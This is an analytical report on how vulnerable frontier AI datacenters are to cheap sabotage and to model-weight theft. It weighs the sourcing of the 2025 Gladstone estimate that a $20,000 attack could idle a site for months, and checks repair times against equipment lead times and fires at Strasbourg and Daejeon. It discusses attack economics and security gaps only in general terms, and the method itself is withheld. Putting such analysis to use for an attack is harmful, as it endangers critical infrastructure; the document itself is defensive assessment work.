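# The vulnerability of frontier AI datacenters to cheap sabotage and to theft of model weights

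## What a frontier AI datacenter contains and what an attacker could want from it

A frontier AI datacenter is a building or campus whose chips train or run the most capable AI models. In April 2025 Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the US government on AI security, published *America’s Superintelligence Project*, in which Harris and Harris (2025) estimated that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 would idle a $2 billion datacenter for over six months. They also argued, according to Perrigo’s TIME article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, that neither the datacenters nor the AI companies could keep a capable state from stealing their models. The harm from either event would depend on what the site holds and what its owner has elsewhere.

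### The parts of a site

The main equipment in an AI datacenter is its accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that are suited to the arithmetic AI models need. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) lists five components of any datacenter: computing hardware, data storage, a network, a power supply and cooling. AI datacenters use far more power in a given space than others do. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, one standard rack of 72 accelerators draws over 100 kilowatts, around ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary datacenter. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it to large equipment outdoors. Electricity comes from the grid, from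 power plants on the site or from both, and backup generators, usually diesel, run when that supply is interrupted.

Building a site also takes many people. About 3,000 workers were at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, in July 2025. Construction crews on this scale come from several organisations, and Epoch AI concedes that vetting everyone is hard. After a site opens, Harris and Harris point out, parts keep failing, so replacement equipment keeps arriving. The owner can't hide the site either, because its cooling equipment is visible in satellite images.

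All these parts have to work at once. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) describes a Meta site with 83,000 accelerators in five buildings, planned as a single machine. The chips slow down if they get too little cooling, and they sit idle if the network can't deliver data fast enough. Even a local power shortage can affect a whole training job, because the branch of the power supply with the least spare capacity limits how hard engineers can run every accelerator in a large job.

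The accelerators are tightly coupled because each computes on its own slice of the data, then all of them exchange results and update the model before any starts on the next slice. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) calculates that with 100,000 accelerators, something fails every 18 minutes and restarting the whole job takes up to 10 minutes. That leaves 8 minutes of useful work in every 18, or 44 percent. The paper proposes dividing the accelerators into groups of several thousand, each training its own copy of the model. When one group fails, the others carry on, which shortens the stall to 3 minutes and raises useful time to 80 percent.

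A failed job restarts from a checkpoint, a saved state of the partly trained model, so an ordinary fault sets training back by only minutes. In a Meta job on about 32,000 accelerators, memory faults and other failures inside the servers caused most of the interruptions, and the cooling system caused 0.3 percent of them. We can learn almost nothing from such records about how a site recovers when something much larger than a server breaks.

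### Present scale

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, was the largest AI datacenter in operation. It can supply 1,246 megawatts to its computing equipment and holds the equivalent of 1.475 million Nvidia H100 chips. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which serves Anthropic, is second at 1,037 megawatts.

The ranking is approximate. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, still listed New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. Epoch infers power from satellite images of cooling equipment, permits and chip counts, and reports that its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For Colossus 2, that gives a range of roughly 890 to 1,740 megawatts.

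These sites are now larger than the $2 billion facility in the Gladstone claim. Epoch AI estimates the cost of construction and equipment for the Abilene campus at $32 billion, sixteen times that facility's value. An attack that could stop the smaller site might stop one building at a campus like Abilene or the whole campus, depending on how much infrastructure the buildings share.

### What a thief gains and still lacks

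Model weights are the numbers a model has learned in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. In a 2024 report on protecting weights, the US research organisation RAND called them the "crown jewels" of an AI company because they embody the data, methods and computing power the company has paid for.

Stealing a model's weights saves a thief more than the cost of one training run. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives Epoch's estimates that the final run took less than a quarter of the computing used for research and development at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went into experiments, dead ends and unreleased models, none of which a thief has to repeat. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, observed that customising a model with openly released weights typically takes far less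 skill, money and computing power than training one. The same applies to a stolen copy, including for someone who wants to remove the developer's safeguards.

Whoever holds the weights still needs software that fits the model's design and accelerators to run it on. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) emphasizes the need for accelerators. It supposes that the computing used for training levels off at about the amount GPT-4 took, while the computing used to answer each request grows a hundredfold. Stealing weights would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-sized model, a cost that falls about fourfold every year. A thief who wanted to run the model on the scale of today's leading services would spend far more on running it than the theft had saved.

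The first half of that supposition has not come true, since Ostrovsky reports that the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year. The running costs exist either way, but how much they protect the owner depends on the thief's purpose. A company that wants to serve millions of customers needs its own datacenters, but an intelligence service with a few hundred important tasks may not.

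Someone who steals weights gets a finished model but not the ability to build the next one. That requires what a 2026 RAND report calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, such insights halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A developer who starts two years later can therefore match an old model with an eighth of the computing, so stolen weights lose value quickly. RAND judges that stolen know-how could save an adversary years. Employees can also remember it and take it with them when they leave, which no limit on outgoing data will prevent.

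### Three harms

An attacker can make a datacenter unusable or compromise the secrecy of what it contains, and that secrecy can be lost in two ways.

- Sabotage is deliberate damage, physical or digital, meant to stop the site from working. The owner loses the use of it.
- Exfiltration means copying weights or other secrets out of the systems that hold them. The owner still has everything, and so does somebody else.
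- Surveillance means observing what people use a model for, or how its developer builds it, without taking a copy. One route is a side channel, information that leaks from a machine's physical behaviour or traffic, such as its power use or its timing.

A site can be well protected against theft but vulnerable to sabotage, or the reverse. Encrypted storage won't protect the weights from a fire, and a guarded fence won't stop an intruder who comes in through the network. Some precautions against one threat also increase the risk from the other. A company that keeps its weights at ten sites can lose one and go on serving customers, but a thief then has ten places to try. Keeping the only copy in one closely guarded building makes theft harder, but losing that building would be a disaster.

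Weight theft is also harder to detect than sabotage. Everybody notices when a datacenter goes down, but copying a model's weights doesn't change how the model works, so the developer may never find out. A short list of known thefts is therefore less reassuring than a short list of known sabotage attacks.

### A site, a service and a programme

Harris and Harris go from a facility being "out of commission" to American efforts being set back "by months or even years". An outage at one facility does not imply a national delay of that length without further facts.

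Connor Martin's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (Council on Foreign Relations) describes two cases from 2026 in which the harm differed by level. In March, Iranian drones struck Amazon cloud datacenters in the Gulf. Amazon concluded in September that it could not restore data that customers had stored only at two of the damaged facilities, but most customers were working again in other regions, from backups or copies. In October, Ukrainian drones hit three datacenters of the Russian internet company Yandex, disrupting email, payments and navigation across Russia. Martin expects almost no effect on the worldwide AI race, in which Russia is far behind, but a real setback for Russian AI, because the supercomputers at those sites ran on Nvidia chips that Russia cannot easily replace.

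Neither case transfers neatly to a frontier site. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power swings in datacenters, describes an ordinary cloud datacenter as running tens or hundreds of millions of separate jobs, each a tiny load. Such jobs can be moved a few at a time. A large training job keeps tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators so closely in step that when they all pause together, the cluster's power draw can fall by 80 to 95 percent in a fraction of a second. Moving that job requires a cluster of similar size, with a similar network, in one place or in a few well-connected places.

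Serving users, which engineers call inference, lies in between. Each request is small, and any site with the weights and free accelerators can answer it. Lee expects inference sites to be closer to users than training sites are, for speed, which would make them harder to substitute, but Epoch AI argues more convincingly that distance matters little for chatbots. A signal from Texas takes about 50 milliseconds to reach Tokyo, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a thousand words. The obstacle to moving requests elsewhere is usually a shortage of free accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that datacenters typically use 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity, but it attributes the gap to idle time and maintenance, and an operator cannot count on all of the unused capacity in an emergency.

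Serving sites offer a thief more openings than training sites do, although the loss of a training site does more damage. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in accelerator memory, notes that training tends to run on uniform, purpose-built clusters under close control. Serving spreads the finished weights over rented accelerators and shared datacenters in many places, where they stay unchanged through millions of requests.

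The harm to a developer's programme depends on how much of its computing is at the damaged site and whether the work can move elsewhere. Suppose a developer has three equal sites and one goes down for six months. If it can shift jobs to the other two, it loses a third of its computing, equivalent to two months of its total capacity. If its next model needs the lost site because no other is big enough, the delay is closer to six months.

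Public information does not make clear which of these is closer to the truth for real developers. In its guide, Epoch AI guessed with little confidence that single-site training would remain the norm for two years. Salpekar and colleagues write that a cluster of more than 100,000 accelerators inevitably spans several buildings. Their design places separate groups in separate buildings, so a run might survive the loss of one, but they built it to handle failed servers and did not test it against the loss of a building. Colossus 2, the biggest site in the world, has about 8 percent of the power capacity at the 99 sites that Epoch AI covers. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the sites it tracked in September 2026 held an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing. Colossus 2 therefore has a few percent of the world total, though it may be a very large part of what its owner has.

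During a long outage, the owner's site would also fall behind others. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that trend continued, a record-holding site that shut down for seven months would reopen with half the capacity of the new largest site.

### The kinds of evidence

The $20,000 figure comes from an inspection by people with experience of such operations. An inspection like this can establish that they see a way to stop a site, but not how likely they are to succeed, and the length of the outage is still an estimate. Equipment delivery times and past accidents are direct evidence of how long an outage could last, although no one chose what the accidents damaged. The 2026 strikes were deliberate and their damage is documented, but they were carried out by states at war, under conditions quite different from those of a covert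 operation in peacetime. Stated threats and uncovered plots are evidence of intent but not of ability.

The evidence on theft and surveillance is more indirect. A threat model, such as RAND's with its five security levels, describes what an attacker of a given skill could do, whether or not anyone has done it. Laboratory experiments show that information can leak under conditions the experimenters chose, often with better access than a spy would have. Records of theft show that some attackers succeeded, but they omit thefts that nobody noticed. Developers know more about their own defences than outsiders do, but they have commercial reasons to describe them favourably.

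## The 2025 Gladstone report: an inspection by former special forces operators

In November 2024 two consultants, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, went through a working AI datacenter with a team of former special forces operators and intelligence professionals who were assessing its security. The brothers' headline claim about cheap sabotage comes from what one operator told them and from a short answer by the site's head of security.

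### The visit and the interviews

The visit was part of a twelve-month project in which Harris and Harris studied how the US government could back an effort to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every task) without China stealing or wrecking it. They interviewed more than 100 people, including researchers and executives at the leading AI companies, people who had run hacking campaigns for governments, constitutional lawyers, and executives of firms that design and build datacenters. The passage on physical security fills about two of the report's 62 pages.

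The operators came from "Tier 1" units, the most selective in the US military, such as Delta Force. In *Securing Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution about the report, Edouard Harris said that one operator walked around asking what would happen if someone did various things to a piece of equipment. According to Harris, the operator then said he could think of one or two operations that would disable the site for about a year.

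The method was expert judgement, formed during a walk-through. Harris and Harris describe no real or simulated trial of the attack, and they don't give the team's size or the visit's length. Still, someone who has planned attacks notices different things from someone who runs a building. The team found a danger that, as far as the brothers knew, no widely cited assessment had identified. RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights, for example, dealt only with theft.

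The published accounts differ slightly on what the team inspected. In their introduction, Harris and Harris write that they visited "data centers" belonging to hyperscalers, the largest cloud computing companies, but their chapter on datacenter security describes only one visit. Perrigo also mentions one datacenter and reports that a top US technology company operated it, while Harris and Harris write only that it contained hyperscalers' AI clusters. The difference matters a little because the brothers found that security varies widely between AI datacenters, some of which are run by hyperscalers and others by companies that rent out space. The brothers later spoke to people in charge of security at hyperscalers' own sites, but they don't report whether those people found the estimate believable.

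### The authors and their business

The Harris brothers founded an AI company in 2016, which another firm later acquired. In GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris traces their present work to 2020, when OpenAI's language model GPT-3 convinced them that AI was about to advance much faster.

Their current firm sells consulting, training and software to the US government. In a press release, Gladstone AI (2024) claimed to have written the first government-commissioned action plan on advanced AI and to have delivered the first GPT-4-based application to the US Air Force. The vendor directory entry *Gladstone AI* describes a web application that helps officials search procurement contracts. Federal Compass' contract data page, *Flight Test Modernization Using Artificial Intelligence*, lists an Air Force contract with the firm. The action plan cost $250,000, according to VentureBeat's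 *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*. Mark Beall, one of the plan's three authors, left the firm to run an AI safety political fund, which he launched the day the plan came out.

Gladstone stands to gain customers when officials worry about AI security, and Harris and Harris offer several times in the report to brief readers on what they left out. This commercial interest is ordinary for a consultancy and doesn't make the finding wrong, but it makes an outside check more valuable.

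The firm has relied on unnamed insiders before. Harris and Harris told The Washington Times (2024), without saying which companies had problems, that some assessments of security at AI labs were "totally untethered to reality". Insiders also told them, in an investigation that ended in early 2024, that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. The brothers repeat this in the 2025 report and cite several public cases of Chinese spying, none of them a theft of weights, to show that the concern was justified.

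### Where each number comes from

The cost estimate comes from one operator who, according to Harris and Harris, has first-hand experience of the relevant kind of operation in front-line conditions. He thought an attacker with all the necessary parts could destroy a key component of the datacenter's infrastructure for under $20,000. It is unclear from his published words whether that figure includes the parts.

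The length of the outage is the security lead's estimate. When Harris and Harris asked him how long the facility would take to come back online after such an attack, he replied, "A year? Six months at least." They redacted the rest of his answer, so any reasoning he gave is not public. He was answering from memory about a matter that falls more to whoever orders the equipment. His estimate is also hard to reconcile with the brothers' remark that many critical components are on back-order for years. Both could be true if an owner has spares or can get priority from suppliers, and Harris and Harris concede that special government powers could shorten the wait considerably.

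The operator was talking about a component. The claim that losing it would stop the whole site goes further, and the public evidence for that claim is that the security lead answered a question that assumed it was true.

The $2 billion value and the range of $20,000 to $30,000 are the authors' own figures. They don't explain why the operator's "under 20k" became $20,000 to $30,000. A footnote gives a budget of less than $30,000 for an attack later listed as a second vulnerability, so the range may combine the two. Their range is higher than the operator's figure, which makes their claim more cautious than his.

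The figures changed again as the story was retold:

| Version | Cost of the attack | Value of the site | Outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator and the security lead | under $20,000 | none given | at least six months, perhaps a year |
| Harris and Harris, on the visit | $20,000 to $30,000 | $2 billion | over six months |
| Harris and Harris, in their recommendations | $20,000 | multi-billion | six months |
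| Perrigo | as little as $20,000 | $2 billion | six months to a year |
| The Cognitive Revolution | "$30" in the transcript, presumably $30,000 | $10 billion | about a year |

Perrigo's wording is close to the report's, but it limits the outage to a year, while the report gives no upper limit. The podcast differs more from the report, valuing the site at five times as much and presenting the longer of the security lead's two guesses as the operator's own estimate.

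### Cost against damage

Compared with the value of the whole site, the attack costs almost nothing:

- $2 billion ÷ $30,000 ≈ 67,000
- $2 billion ÷ $20,000 = 100,000

That gives a ratio of between 1 to 67,000 and 1 to 100,000, but the owner gets the site back. If we assume a useful life of five years, six months out of action costs the owner a tenth of the site's value, or $200 million, and the ratio becomes about 1 to 7,000 to 1 to 10,000. With the podcast's figures, a $10 billion site that stands idle for a year loses $2 billion, and the ratio is again 1 to 67,000.

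The $200 million figure could be too low or too high. It excludes repair costs and lost customers. It is also calculated as if every month of a chip's life were equally valuable, when the early months are worth more because newer chips soon overtake it. But the building and much of its power equipment should last longer than five years, so writing them off over five exaggerates the loss.

The cost of the attack is even less certain, because Harris and Harris don't list what it covers. A real operation also needs people, preparation and money for attempts that fail. Even if these raised the price to $2 million, the damage would be a hundred times the cost. At the original $30,000, the expected damage exceeds the cost if the attack has a better than 1 in 6,700 chance of success.

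So the claim that sabotage is cheap relative to the damage would hold even if the $20,000 figure were far off. It depends much more on the length of the outage. If the owner could repair the site in a week, the loss on the same assumptions would be under $8 million.

The cost does affect who could attack. A government can find $2 million about as easily as $20,000, while a lone saboteur probably can't. On the podcast, Edouard Harris argued that a smart person with a bit of time and money could do it, which would let a state work through proxies and deny involvement, but I don't think that follows from the price.

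The man who gave the estimate had done this kind of work at the front, and it may be more expensive and difficult for someone without his experience.

### The cheap fix

Perrigo's article omits a qualification that Harris and Harris put directly after their headline figure. According to one operator, simple, cheap additions to a site would block the lowest-cost versions of the attack. Near the end of the report, they estimate that the fix would cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

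At $300,000, the fix would cost 0.015 percent of the value of a $2 billion site. For an owner who would lose $200 million in a successful attack, it would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of one over the life of the site by 0.15 percentage points.

The $20,000 figure therefore describes a site without the fix. Harris and Harris have not reported whether the owner of the inspected site installed it, but on the podcast Edouard Harris said that the vulnerabilities remained and were "universal, basically". The fix blocks the cheapest variants but may not block more expensive ones, and the brothers give no remedy for the second vulnerability.

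The 2025 Gladstone report recommends forcing an attacker into an operation large enough to trace back to a government, so that the threat of retaliation becomes credible. It does not present an impenetrable site as a realistic goal. A fix can serve the report's purpose even if it only increases the resources an attack requires.

### Two reported attacks

The Harris brothers told Perrigo about two incidents that they said they had learned of from national security officials and datacenter operators. In one, somebody attacked an AI datacenter of a top US technology company and stole intellectual property. In the other, an attacker targeted a specific component of a similar datacenter and, if successful, would have taken the whole facility offline for months. Neither incident appears in the unredacted text of the report, and Perrigo gives no date, company or culprit for either.

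The second incident is more relevant to the sabotage claim. If it happened as described, somebody outside the inspection team had also decided that one component was worth attacking, and had tried it. We don't know whether the attempt failed because the defences worked or because the attacker made a mistake, and a single failed attempt is poor evidence that such attacks are easy. The first incident may not have involved weights, since "intellectual property" could also mean source code or chip designs.

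Later accounts made both incidents look better established than they are. OECD's *US AI Datacenters Face Chinese Espionage and Sabotage Risks* is an entry that software wrote from press coverage for a public monitor of AI incidents. It says the report documents past attacks in which "AI model intellectual property" was stolen, but the only public source for them is what the brothers told TIME. The software also classed copies of the TIME article on two other websites as evidence of an incident, and the original as evidence of only a hazard. Raw Story's *'Brutal gut-punch': Report details new national security threat posed by China* called the report "government-sponsored". Neither Perrigo nor Harris and Harris describe it that way, and Raw Story may have confused it with the 2024 action plan.

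### The evidence on theft

The report's most specific evidence for the claim that AI companies cannot protect their models comes from a former OpenAI researcher. He told the brothers about two weaknesses in the company's security. One could have exposed the weights of its most valuable model. The company's own testers had found and recorded the other, which in his assessment would have let any employee copy weights out unnoticed. He said security staff and managers knew about both and did nothing for months. He did not know whether anyone had fixed them since.

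An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that it was "not entirely clear" what the claims referred to, that they appeared outdated, and that a board committee oversees a rigorous security programme. The spokesperson didn't deny that the weaknesses had existed or show that they had been fixed. The researcher had left the company, and Harris and Harris don't say when his knowledge of it ends. No documents or second witness support his account.

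Even if he was right on every point, only employees could have exploited the second weakness, so a foreign intelligence service would have had to recruit one or take over an employee's account. Harris and Harris add that if they had heard the news, China probably had too. That is a guess, since they heard it from a former employee who chose to tell them.

The wider claim rests on the opinions of people with relevant experience. An expert who often works with AI companies estimated that they would need at least a year and a half to two years to reach RAND's fourth security level, which is meant to stop most standard operations by the most capable states. He thought the fifth and highest level would almost certainly require new buildings. The brothers also knew of several teams studying whether an existing datacenter could be upgraded to the fifth level, and the preliminary answer was no. Edouard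 Harris told Perrigo that dozens of sites could end up as "stranded assets" for this reason.

Some of these opinions sound firmer in the report's summary than in its body. The summary says China has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier AI company. In the body, the brothers attribute this judgement to one former defence official and add more general concerns about pressure on staff with family in China. They also concede that several researchers said security at the companies had improved somewhat over the previous year.

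Perrigo found outside support for the report's claims about theft. Greg Allen, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out that criminal gangs had obtained Nvidia's intellectual property by hacking, and said China's intelligence services are far more capable than those gangs. His argument is reasonable and doesn't depend on anything the Harris brothers saw or heard. Perrigo quotes no independent expert on whether a $20,000 attack could stop a datacenter.

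Harris and Harris also argue that sabotage can lead to theft. If an attacker destroys a developer's most secure site during a race to build superintelligence, the developer has to stop work or move to a less secure site, where the weights are easier to steal. They conclude that anyone in such a race must protect the building in order to protect the weights. In a footnote they accept an exception, which they credit to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. If the US and China only want to hold each other back, the developer can stop work after an attack and lock the weights away, which is relatively easy.

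The report does not take a side on whether there should be a national superintelligence project. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, accepted much of what the brothers had found, but he saw the number of weaknesses to fix, and the concentration of power that fixing them would require, as reasons to avoid such a project and try to rebuild trust with China. The brothers replied that the tools to verify a deal with China don't exist yet.

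### How far to trust the estimate

The estimate deserves some weight because the operator had rare experience and saw a real site, and the person responsible for the site's security answered as though a long outage was plausible. Harris and Harris also have a good reason for withholding the method, since they say people asked them not to publish it while the weakness remained.

But the secrecy means readers cannot check the estimate. The brothers say an unredacted version circulated inside the White House. The White House did not respond to Perrigo's request for comment, so his article includes no official assessment of the estimate.

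The inference from one site to all sites is weaker. On the podcast, Edouard Harris called the vulnerabilities practically universal. Yet Harris and Harris write that security practices vary widely and follow no consistent framework, and the only inspection they describe is of one building in 2024. Datacenters may share a weakness in their basic design even though their owners guard them differently. The later conversations with hyperscalers' security staff might have confirmed this, but Harris and Harris don't report that they did.

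On the podcast, Jeremie Harris said they did not believe they had everything right, and his brother hoped that specialists would read the report and point out mistakes. They had often seen one expert invalidate another's recommendation by mentioning a technique the other had never heard of. The same could happen to their own estimate, since a former soldier who knows exactly how to destroy a component may know much less about how quickly engineers can work around its loss.

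Mowshowitz's *On the Gladstone Report* discusses Gladstone's 2024 action plan, which came out before the inspection, so it doesn't help in assessing the $20,000 estimate. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a study carried out with graduate researchers at Columbia University, treats keeping AI computing running as a national security priority, but this doesn't amount to a second estimate.

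A proper test would send a second team to several sites without telling it what the first team concluded. The team would estimate the full cost of an attack, and engineers at each site would independently work out how much of the site would stop running and for how long. Harris and Harris recommend something similar for new datacenters, with former special operators taking part in mock attacks and planning exercises during design and construction.

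The attack's cost will be hard to check publicly while the method stays secret, but the repair time is easier to check.

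## How long a damaged datacenter takes to repair: equipment orders and past accidents

The security lead at the site that Harris and Harris visited guessed that an outage would last at least six months and perhaps a year. His guess can be checked against the delivery times that consultancies publish for new equipment, and against public records of several datacenters that recovered from fires or cooling failures.

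### Delivery times

A piece of equipment's lead time is the wait between ordering it and receiving it. *Mind the gap*, by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, gives average lead times for large transformers, which change the voltage of the electricity supply, from the firm's survey in the second quarter of 2025. McKinsey's *The $7 trillion data center build-out* gives upper figures for North America. *Supply chain*, by the construction consultancy Linesight, covers the most kinds of equipment and combines the firm's own market data with a survey of suppliers in the second quarter of 2026.

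| Equipment | Lead time in weeks | Source | Region and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power transformers (large units, as in substations) | 128 on average | Wood Mackenzie | US, 2025 |
| Step-up transformers for power plants | 143 on average | Wood Mackenzie | US, 2025 |
| Transformers for datacenters | up to 50 | McKinsey | North America |
| Medium-voltage switchgear (switches and breakers that route power and isolate faults) | up to 80 | McKinsey | North America |
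| Standard switchgear and uninterruptible power supplies | low 30s to 40 for much of the market | Linesight | Americas, 2026 |
| Large generators | 100 to 105 | Linesight | Americas, 2025 to 2026 |
| Chillers, air handlers and cooling towers | about 20 to 43 | Linesight | Worldwide, 2026 |

The two figures for switchgear are far apart because McKinsey reports how long an order can take, while Linesight reports how long most orders take. The transformer figures probably differ because they cover different sizes. Power Magazine reports that small distribution transformers have become easier to get, while large units still take more than two years.

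Waits for large transformers have not shortened much since 2025. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* puts the wait at over 12 months for most power transformers and over 24 months for the largest. In July 2026, The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* cited industry trackers' estimates of three to five years for the largest.

All these figures are for a buyer who joins the back of the queue, but the owner of a damaged site may not have to. A company building several datacenters already has equipment on order, so it can send a unit meant for a new site to the damaged one and open the new site late. Owners also buy second-hand equipment, or parts from suppliers with no track record in datacenters, according to *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), a report by the Uptime Institute, which certifies datacenters. This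 is risky because substitute parts are thought to have contributed to several failures.

A long lead time doesn't always mean a long outage. Generators are among the slowest items to arrive, but a site that uses them only as backup can run without them as long as it has grid power.

### Why orders take so long

Transformer lead times averaged around 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. An owner who had to order a replacement in 2024 could therefore expect to wait more than twice as long as in 2021.

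Datacenters are only one cause of the transformer shortage. Every new renewable power plant needs a transformer to connect to the grid, and Wood Mackenzie says that electric vehicles and heat pumps have raised demand for smaller transformers and switchgear. Much of the existing stock is also old. EE Power's *Transformer supply chain woes persist as energy demand grows* reports that more than half of the distribution transformers in service in the US have run for over three decades. Power Magazine reports that demand since 2019 has risen by 274 percent for step-up transformers and 116 percent for substation transformers. Wood Mackenzie modeled a 30 percent shortfall in the US supply of power transformers for 2025.

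AI matters more for generators. Linesight estimates that the wait for a large generator was 60 to 70 weeks in 2024, before rising above 100. It attributes the wait to demand from AI and the largest cloud companies, complicated manufacturing and testing, and a shortage of factory capacity. When delivery takes two years, developers reserve factory slots further ahead, which lengthens the queue and leaves fewer slots for anyone with an urgent need.

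The waits may get shorter. Linesight says more than 80 percent of suppliers of slow-to-arrive equipment are investing in new or larger factories, and it expects some relief in late 2026 and 2027. Rystad Energy expects factories with nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes of new transformer capacity to open in 2026.

### What a spare unit covers

Operators guard against equipment failure through redundancy, which means installing more units than a site needs. Suppose a building needs four cooling units and each is out of service 2 percent of the time. If failures are unrelated, a building with exactly four units is short of cooling 7.8 percent of the time. With a fifth unit, it is short only when at least two are out at once, which happens 0.4 percent of the time.

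But failures sometimes share a cause. A fire or flood in a room that holds all five units can ruin them all, and a sixth in the same room would not help.

Putting equipment in separate rooms doesn't always protect it from fire. In March 2021 a fire broke out at a site in Strasbourg belonging to OVHcloud, a French cloud company. *Rapport d'enquête sur l'incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022), by France's industrial accident investigator, BEA-RI, found that the fire began almost simultaneously in a power unit and in the batteries connected to it, which were in a different room. The site had generators, batteries and two grid connections, each able to stand in for the other, but it still shut down because firefighters needed the power off in all four buildings. OVHcloud built its next datacenter there with more separation. Techzine's *OVH opens fire-fortified datacenter at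 the site of its 2021 fire* reports that the batteries are outdoors in fire-rated containers and that the server halls are isolated from the equipment that supports them.

An extra unit that is already installed takes over at once when another fails, so users may notice nothing, but the site then has no backup until a replacement arrives, perhaps a year later. A spare in storage shortens the repair but can't prevent the interruption. If it is kept in another building, it will survive whatever destroyed the original.

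The most thorough form of redundancy duplicates the whole system. The American Security Project counts the AI hardware as part of that system, so duplicating it would roughly double the cost of a site. Owners of training sites may not think this is worth the money, since a training job can restart from a checkpoint after a short interruption. Donnellan and colleagues report that some large AI sites were built quickly, with designs like those of cryptocurrency mines, which have little redundancy. More recent evidence suggests a trend towards Tier III, the second highest of the Uptime Institute's four grades. Donnellan and colleagues also write that the causes and frequency of failures at AI training sites are not yet well understood.

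### A repair, step by step

The table covers a site that has lost a large piece of equipment it cannot run without. It compares an owner who has a compatible spare with one who has to order a replacement. The 40-week delivery time is the upper end of Linesight's range for standard switchgear and most cooling equipment in the Americas. The other durations are assumptions for illustration.

| Stage | With a spare | Without a spare |
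|---|---|---|
| Make the site safe and assess the damage | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Specify and order a replacement | none | 2 weeks |
| Delivery | 1 week | 40 weeks |
| Installation | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Testing and restart | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| **Total** | **8 weeks** | **49 weeks** |

Nearly all the difference comes from delivery. If every other stage took twice as long, the owner without a spare would need 58 weeks instead of 49.

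Without a spare, the outage lasts nine weeks plus the lead time. The security lead's estimate of six months to a year therefore corresponds to a lead time of 17 to 43 weeks. That range is very close to the 20 to 43 weeks that Linesight reports for cooling equipment, and it also covers standard switchgear, so his estimate fits the loss of this kind of equipment with no spare. It would be too short for a large power transformer, which takes 128 weeks to deliver. Losing one would shut the site down for more than two and a half years, unless the owner could borrow a replacement or get earlier delivery.

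The timeline also assumes that the whole site stops. If the lost equipment served only a quarter of the site and the rest could keep working, the owner would lose the equivalent of about 12 weeks of full operation over the 49 weeks of repair.

### Strasbourg, 2021

The OVHcloud fire gives some idea of how quickly a well-equipped owner can recover. The fire destroyed one building, SBG2, and four of the twelve rooms in its neighbour, SBG1. BEA-RI did not establish the root cause. The rooms where the fire started had fire detectors but no automatic extinguishing system.

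OVHcloud's recovery log, *Laatste informatie ons terrein in Straatsburg* (2021), records that two containers, one with high-voltage equipment and one with network equipment, left the company's factory two days after the fire. The company began restarting the surviving buildings on 17 March, a week after the fire. On 19 March smoke appeared in a battery room in SBG1, and the company had to cut power to two buildings again, which paused the restart until 22 March.

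According to OVHcloud's *Fire at our Strasbourg Site* (2021), the two buildings that had escaped serious damage, SBG3 and SBG4, were operational by 2 April. Restoring every service in them took until 23 April, partly because of soot. In SBG3 alone, more than 80 specialists cleaned as many as 600 or 700 servers a day. OVHcloud never restarted SBG1, and the trade publication DCD reported that staff moved SBG1's servers to other buildings.

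Customers recovered on a different schedule from the site because many could move elsewhere. Of the 120,000 services affected, 113,000 were fully back by 23 April, just over six weeks after the fire. OVHcloud had lost 14,046 servers, but it makes its own, so it released 2,000 from stock and doubled its factory's output to more than 3,000 a week, enough to replace the loss in about five weeks. An AI company that buys its accelerators from a chipmaker can't increase production itself.

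Eighteen months after the fire, Computer Weekly's *OVHcloud opens new datacentre in Strasbourg at site of March 2021 fire* reported the opening of a new €30 million building. BEA-RI records that this building was already under construction on the night of the fire, so replacing a destroyed datacenter from an empty plot might well have taken longer than 18 months.

### Daejeon, 2025

On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire while workers were replacing batteries at a South Korean government datacenter in Daejeon. According to The Korea Times (2025), the fire destroyed 384 batteries and took firefighters nearly 22 hours to put out. Officials at first counted 647 government computer systems out of service and later corrected the number to 709.

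Two days after the fire, South Korea's interior ministry said that critical infrastructure had been repaired but that restoring the systems would probably take weeks (Asia News Network, *South Korean government struggles to restore services after data centre blaze*, 2025). A day later, officials said they would need up to a month to restore the 96 systems that the fire had damaged directly (Lee, *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*, 2025).

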